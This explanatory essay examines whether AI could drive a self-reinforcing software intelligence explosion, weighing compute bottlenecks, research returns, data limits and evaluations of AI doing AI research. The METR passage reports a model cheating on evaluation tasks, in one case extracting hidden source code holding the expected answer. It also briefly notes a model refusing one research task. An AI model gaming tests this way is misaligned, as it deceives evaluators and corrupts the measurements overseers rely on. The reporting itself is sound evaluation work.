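They might also improve the training data. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs aren't that different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference in efficiency. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to text written by other models. He also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review even though training compute didn't grow much, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

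Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so a better dataset helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

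Together the two improvements came to only 1.57-fold a year, far below most estimates from historical data. Part of the reason may be that many recipe improvements kept the training of very large models from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small experiment. Filtering may also help small models most, since large ones can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Other small-scale evidence points to faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

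Data improvements matter for the feedback loop because an AI system could make many of them by trial and error, filtering the data in different ways and training a small model on each version. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so much. Patel and Han did not test text written by AI, which might extend the archive.

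### What a compute slowdown would do to forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens if compute drives all AI progress. It measures capability by the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

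Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, except that the input to research is compute for experiments, with no researchers at all:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, efficiency (A) soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and experimental compute have both grown exponentially, so the time horizon has too. In this model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would too.

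One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. If AI has to complete the tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

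To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. If it is right, every tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. This roughly held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening among the largest models. Allowing for that flattening lengthens the delays, and the one-week milestone slips by seven years instead of the two in the main forecast.

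The forecast can't show whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, because the model assumes there can't be one. It treats research progress as depending only on experimental compute, so a million AI researchers working on the same chips would add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model applies only while compute is the main limit on research. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation uses OpenAI's staff numbers, which grew 1.6-fold a year, and the number of automated researchers could grow much faster. The model is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that compute growth did not cause the time horizon's recent acceleration.

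### Why past trends can't separate the two

Suppose every leading developer increased its training compute 4.5-fold each year and gained 0.55 points a year on the capability score used earlier. The table shows four possible explanations for those gains.

| Value of k | Points a year from compute | Points a year from better methods | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 54-fold |
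| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.4-fold |

All four rows fit the record perfectly. More years of the same trend wouldn't help researchers tell them apart, because compute and methods would still be rising together. Researchers need models whose compute departed from the trend, and developers don't choose those departures at random.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased if the quality of a developer's methods is correlated with how much data it trains on. A developer with unusually good methods might train on more data because it also has better engineers, or on less because it can beat its rivals without the expense. In the first case, gains from better methods would be attributed to compute and algorithmic progress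 would be understated, while in the second it would be overstated. In simulations where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation produced 93%.

Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, suggest that the 2024 estimate was too high. They find that additional training data improves a model about nine times as much as it appears to in the historical data. Taken at face value, this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

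Even if we knew exactly how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods, we wouldn't know what produced the better methods. AI companies hired more researchers while they were buying more chips, and the researchers used many of those chips for experiments, so we can't tell from the record whether better methods came from the people or from the experiments. This is the most important question about a software explosion, because it would multiply researchers but not chips.

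In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements as the others, skill and effort would be the main inputs, and adding automated researchers should help a lot. If they found far fewer, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods that developers discover in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to test this at the frontier.

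### What this means for hardware doubling

By nearly every estimate, compute has contributed a lot to AI progress, but mostly because companies spent more on it. The 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar accounts for only about a sixth of the doublings in training compute. On the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress, more compute produced nearly half of the gains at the frontier, so cheaper computing power directly produced about 8% of them. If compute produced all of the progress, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the direct contribution of cheaper computing power would still be only about 17%.

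Compute growth is self-reinforcing only if more capable AI makes compute grow faster, through better chip designs or higher revenue. Compute could have contributed a lot to past AI progress even if both of these effects are weak.

If computing power accounts for a large share of AI progress, that makes a software explosion less likely, if anything. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would lose the gains from larger training runs and any part of "algorithmic" progress that came from using old methods at larger scale.

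## Whether research returns and bottlenecks would stop the feedback loop

If the stock of chips stays fixed, further progress has to come from research. In the growth models, a fully automated loop accelerates when r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. Several estimates of r for software are so close to 1 that ordinary measurement error could determine whether they fall above or below it. The estimates also come from periods when researchers had more compute every year, so they may be too high for a loop that runs on existing chips.

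### Estimates of r from past software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If a program's efficiency grows 30% a year while the effort behind it grows 20%, r is 1.5. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this method with more careful statistical methods and found that it could be wrong by a factor of three.

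Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on a shared platform. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, which suggests an explosion. A model fitted to the whole series, which allows for sudden jumps such as Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020, gives 0.83, which suggests fading growth. The lower figure deserves more weight because it uses all the data.

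For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, which they used to update very vague initial assumptions about r. They measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
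| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest source. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT algorithms had kept pace with Moore's law because they had read that better algorithms mattered at least as much there as better hardware.

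The choice of input is a deeper problem. Estimates that count authors leave out the growing compute those authors used, while the chess estimate counts Stockfish tests and leaves out the people. The chess figure therefore measures the returns to experiments, which AI researchers couldn't multiply without more chips. Effort may also follow progress rather than cause it, since people move into fields that look promising. When Erdil and colleagues re-examined the American productivity data of Bloom and his co-authors, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

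Figures from the leading AI companies are more relevant but even rougher. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that these companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that AI efficiency grew three- to tenfold. Dividing the doublings in efficiency by the doublings in staff gives an r between 1.0 and 3.3. If the input is compute instead, and compute grew 3.3-fold a year as the world's stock of AI chips did, r is between 0.9 and 1.9. These calculations use the same shortcut that failed for Stockfish.

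Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to combine the evidence in Forethought's 2025 report on software-driven explosions. They gave most weight to the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision, the field they thought closest to leading AI. They also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because algorithms' efficiency typically improved 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7%. They then allowed for gains from post-training and entirely new capabilities, which these figures exclude and which might each double r. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

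Eth and Davidson lower this estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Past researchers could look for methods that worked at scales nobody had tried, and each new scale brought easy discoveries, but there would be no new scales to explore during a software explosion.

Values of r between 0.5 and 2 lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, and that researchers never duplicate one another's work. If r is 0.5, each successive doubling takes twice as long, and efficiency grows about 13-fold in the first year. If r is 2, each successive doubling takes 29% less time, and the equation has efficiency reaching infinity after about three and a half months.

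### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A sceptic can accept that r is high but doubt that it would stay high if the number of AI researchers suddenly grew, because they would all need compute. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well one input can stand in for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If a company doing the same research as cheaply as possible then uses 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only half a percent more, σ is 0.5. A standard formula turns σ into a speed of research:

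speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In this example, compute and labour both start at 1, so the speed is also 1. Labour then rises a hundredfold, or ten-thousandfold, while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
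| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Near the ceiling, research effort hardly grows while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software explosion. Epoch AI had raised it using an estimated σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at about six times its present speed.

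Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from AI companies' own choices. The paper uses data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could substitute compute for employees.

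Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they treat research compute as the input, so compute wouldn't stop an explosion. But realistic experiments need more compute as models grow. When they instead count how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises. The results differ because frontier experiments got more expensive even as compute got cheaper.

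Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute used for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The estimate of 2.58 also falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the critical value, if compute prices are calculated differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

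### Why the limit might come late

Davidson thinks that compute will eventually limit an explosion, but probably not in its early stages. Economists' estimates of σ usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates also describe what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

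Estimates of σ also depend on how long businesses have to adjust. A factory with too many workers and too few machines can't do much about it within a year. Over decades, businesses redesign production around whatever they have plenty of, and long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, catch bugs before running them, or concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models.

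He also argues that compute isn't quite the right input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This wouldn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models counted, because their number would stay fixed. But over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, and algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme result in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, though Gundlach and colleagues weaken it by finding that much of the measured progress may have come from running older methods at larger scale rather than from research.

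Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With a thousand times the labour, research would then go 10 to 32 times faster, which is extremely fast even at the low end. With 100,000 times the labour, it would go 20 to 316 times faster, so the bottleneck matters a great deal. He put the chance of a very large software explosion within a year, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He chose the lower limit on σ because, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he found it hard to believe that the ceiling on research speed is below 30 times today's. Nobody has measured this ceiling, and a sceptic could accept a lower one.

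He takes another compute problem more seriously. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

### The sceptical estimates of 2026

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, where each gain leads to another of the same size, his estimate puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% improvement would lead to a further 1% to 2%. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, in which each capability point raised research productivity by 9% when 15% was needed, corresponds to a strength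 of 0.6. A loop at 0.6 that is getting stronger could reach 1 fairly soon, but getting there from 0.1 would probably require the kind of conceptual breakthrough that Naam says is missing.

Part of Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's models still needed human help with many short research tasks. This is a good reason to think the loop is weak now, but better models could strengthen it. He also argues that the loop would stay weak under full automation, because diminishing returns don't disappear when AI does all the work. That claim is harder to reconcile with the estimates of r. A fully automated loop could have a strength as low as 0.1 or 0.2 only if r were far lower than any central estimate in the table above, or if extra AI labour added very little to research.

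In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra labour adds little. Running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He ranks these among the strongest diminishing returns he has looked at. If he is right, λ, which measures how much parallel effort helps, is much lower than people who model intelligence explosions assume.

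Naam's evidence is most persuasive for a single hard problem that many agents attack together, but AI research also includes thousands of small, separate questions that agents can divide among themselves. He extends his curves to a billion agents, so Davidson's warning about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude applies to him as much as to the economists. One prominent counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which is widely credited to a large swarm of agents. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his conclusions.

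The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view from research costs. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

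In the notation of the growth models, Garicano and Imas conclude that β is above zero. An explosion requires only that β be below λ. In chip research, for example, r was still around 5 even though ideas got harder to find. Their finding therefore counts against an explosion only to the extent that ideas are quickly getting harder to find. The rise in cost per unit of progress also depends on the scale used to measure progress, as with chess ratings.

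### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly, because AI's mathematical ability improved suddenly. He writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that by the autumn of 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes. He argues that in every field where computers can check answers and AI gets thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than anyone within a few years.

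Patel thinks AI research is that kind of field, because progress comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and because developers can test whether a change improves a model. In the passages Noahpinion quotes, Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since today's AI works about ten times as fast and never stops. He expects researchers this productive to make algorithmic progress radically faster.

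Results in AI research can be checked, but testing a new design for a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with little time or computing power. Small tests can mislead because some methods work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Patel's comparison is therefore better evidence for a rapid rise in the skill of AI researchers than for an equally rapid rise in the speed of research. If σ is 0.71, a 50-fold rise in research labour speeds up research only 3.5 times.

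Naam accepts much of Patel's premise. He expects superhuman AI in fields where machines can generate unlimited practice and check it almost perfectly, including formal mathematics and parts of computer science. He and Patel disagree about how much of AI research is like those fields. A model gets far fewer rounds of practice at choosing which problem matters, or deciding whether an odd result is worth a month of compute, than at proving theorems.

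### Whether AI would run out of data

Data could limit the loop even if compute didn't. Today's models learn mainly from what people have written and built, and an AI that had gone beyond human knowledge would have no such material to learn from. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, describes how developers already get around this in some fields. For example, a model can invent large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out, and train on them. In other fields, answers are harder to check, and models need far more examples than people do. According to the article, learning efficiently from few examples will probably require new approaches to AI, which could add years to forecasts of an explosion within months.

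In the 2026 post, Davidson agrees that data would slow an explosion but thinks the explosion would keep accelerating. He isn't worried about the amount of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one data set in many experiments. He expects data quality to be a bigger problem. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human skill. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI surpasses the best people, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore compute.

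New methods would cause a further problem, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Models handle the transformer well partly because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A method newly invented by an AI would have no such literature. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the ones it invents, until it has written enough about the new methods or can learn from fewer examples.

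Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate because these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer. They then take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still faster than the last. In the growth equation, the handicap lowers k but doesn't change the exponent n. Davidson would be surprised if data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

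This holds only if the handicap is constant. If good training examples become harder to produce the further AI gets beyond human ability, the exponent falls too, and the improvements might stop getting faster. Davidson offers little direct evidence on this, though he points out that data in many areas is already close to expert quality and that progress there may not have slowed. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of examples of good code but far fewer of good research judgement, and they may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

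Data would matter again after a software explosion, when AI had to learn jobs outside AI companies. Davidson calculates that if a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with a potential competitor, but he thinks few could keep refusing once a rival had agreed. So even on his view, AI could become superhuman at AI research many months before it could do most other jobs.

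### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning researchers different compute budgets at random, which would test the compute bottleneck directly. By the formula above, a team whose compute fell to a tenth would work at 43% of its former speed if σ is 2, 32% if it is 1, 28% if it is 0.83 and 18% if it is 0.5. A trial could probably distinguish a σ of 2 from one of 0.5. It would have much more trouble distinguishing 1 from 0.83, because research output varies so much between teams. That difference matters because research speed has no ceiling if σ is 1, but has one at 32 times the present speed if σ is 0.83.

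Cutting some teams' compute to a hundredth would help. The predictions for σ of 1 and 0.83 would then be 10% and 6%, and those teams would have the same ratio of labour to compute as a company that had increased its researchers a hundredfold without adding compute. The trial would also need to last for months, because teams need time to find ways to work with less compute, and a short trial would overstate the bottleneck.

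Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, and they also want to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much is lost when researchers work in parallel. AI companies could answer some of the remaining questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much compute the companies use to run AI models as researchers, a number that every model of the loop depends on.

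## Experiments on how well AI does AI research

Outsiders can test how well AI does AI research without access to the companies' records. The tests range from programming tasks that take a few minutes to open-ended research that takes a week. Models do far better when a computer can score the result.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast, measures a model's ability by how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results.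 The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

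*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon on METR's current tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting from 2023.

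A constant doubling time for the horizon doesn't imply constant gains in ability, because some doublings are harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely increased with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so models could go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, the doublings since models passed 30 minutes represent more progress than the ones just before.

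METR is now running out of tasks that are hard enough. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails, and most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set and re-estimated 14 models, mostly getting results within the old margins of error. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to make, because skilled people must spend days on each one to show how long it takes. The last model on METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

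Cheating made the next measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI R&D.

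### Trials with working programmers

The time horizon measures what a model can do alone, not how much it helps someone who already knows the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of that help, which METR ran in the first half of 2025 with models far weaker than today's. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting one task into several.

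The jobs took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the slowdown would hold in other settings or with later models. The programmers knew their code very well, and the projects had high standards, which left less room for AI to help. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up.

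In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the trial had become very hard to run.

Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten ten-hour jobs, and AI saves nothing on nine of them but cuts the tenth to an hour. AI saves 9% of the total time, but if the programmer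 holds back the tenth job, the trial measures no saving. Many programmers had also started running several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on any one job.

### TasteVal

AI research also requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, an ability that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight open-ended research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar one. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the best 500 million for training a small language model.

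The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This is meant to separate taste from programming skill. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for 40 hours within a total limit of 120 hours. The same rules applied to 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline.

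Efficiency is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a score, divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2. The table also gives the final score, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute efficiency | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
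| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | – | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes the result. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, with an interval from 1.7 to 5 months.

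Final scores rose more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a model that does slightly better overall may reach the expert's score much sooner. Efficiency is closer to the quantity needed for the growth models. But the final scores suggest that the new AI models mostly reach familiar results faster and don't go far beyond them.

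Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either. The tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether models can invent new methods, because good researchers didn't need to invent any within the budget.

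TasteVal also provides evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments, a central question for the compute bottleneck. The 40-hour limit doesn't count the compute a model uses to think. With the same limit, Claude Opus 5.0 had an efficiency of 0.58 at its lowest thinking effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Making it think even more between experiments raised its efficiency by roughly another 38%, but the total cost rose by 53% and the result could be due to chance. So more thinking seems to get more out of the same experiments, at least on small tasks.

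### A week of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reported much worse results. It tested agents running on Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

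Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist.

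AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

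Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent did find a real-world dataset. They acknowledge that the graders knew AI had written the papers, and that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research. Still, two papers that fell so far short are fairly strong evidence that agents of that generation couldn't reliably do this kind of work.

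### Why the two results differ

Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, but that explains only part of the gap. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 matched the final score of the best expert attempt and was 0.84 times as efficient. With almost the same amount of machine time, about a week, it received two clear rejections on the other test.

A major difference is that TasteVal tells the researcher how well each solution performs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helps by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human baseline still came from experts who had seen their scores, which put the models at a disadvantage.

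Even without a score, those models had a specific thing to build. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also had to decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would support it and when to abandon an approach. A separate benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), suggests that models are weak at some of this. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with what human researchers went on to do. The models often found the same topics and methods, but rarely the same concrete approaches, and reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. A proposal can be good without resembling human work, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chances of success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the models weren't simply finding opportunities that people had missed.

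The two studies also set different standards. TasteVal compares models with people who had the same budget, while Kirgis and colleagues judged six days of agents' work by the standard of a top conference. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more chip time. The study didn't include human researchers working for the same six days, so it doesn't show how far the agents were behind a person under the same conditions.

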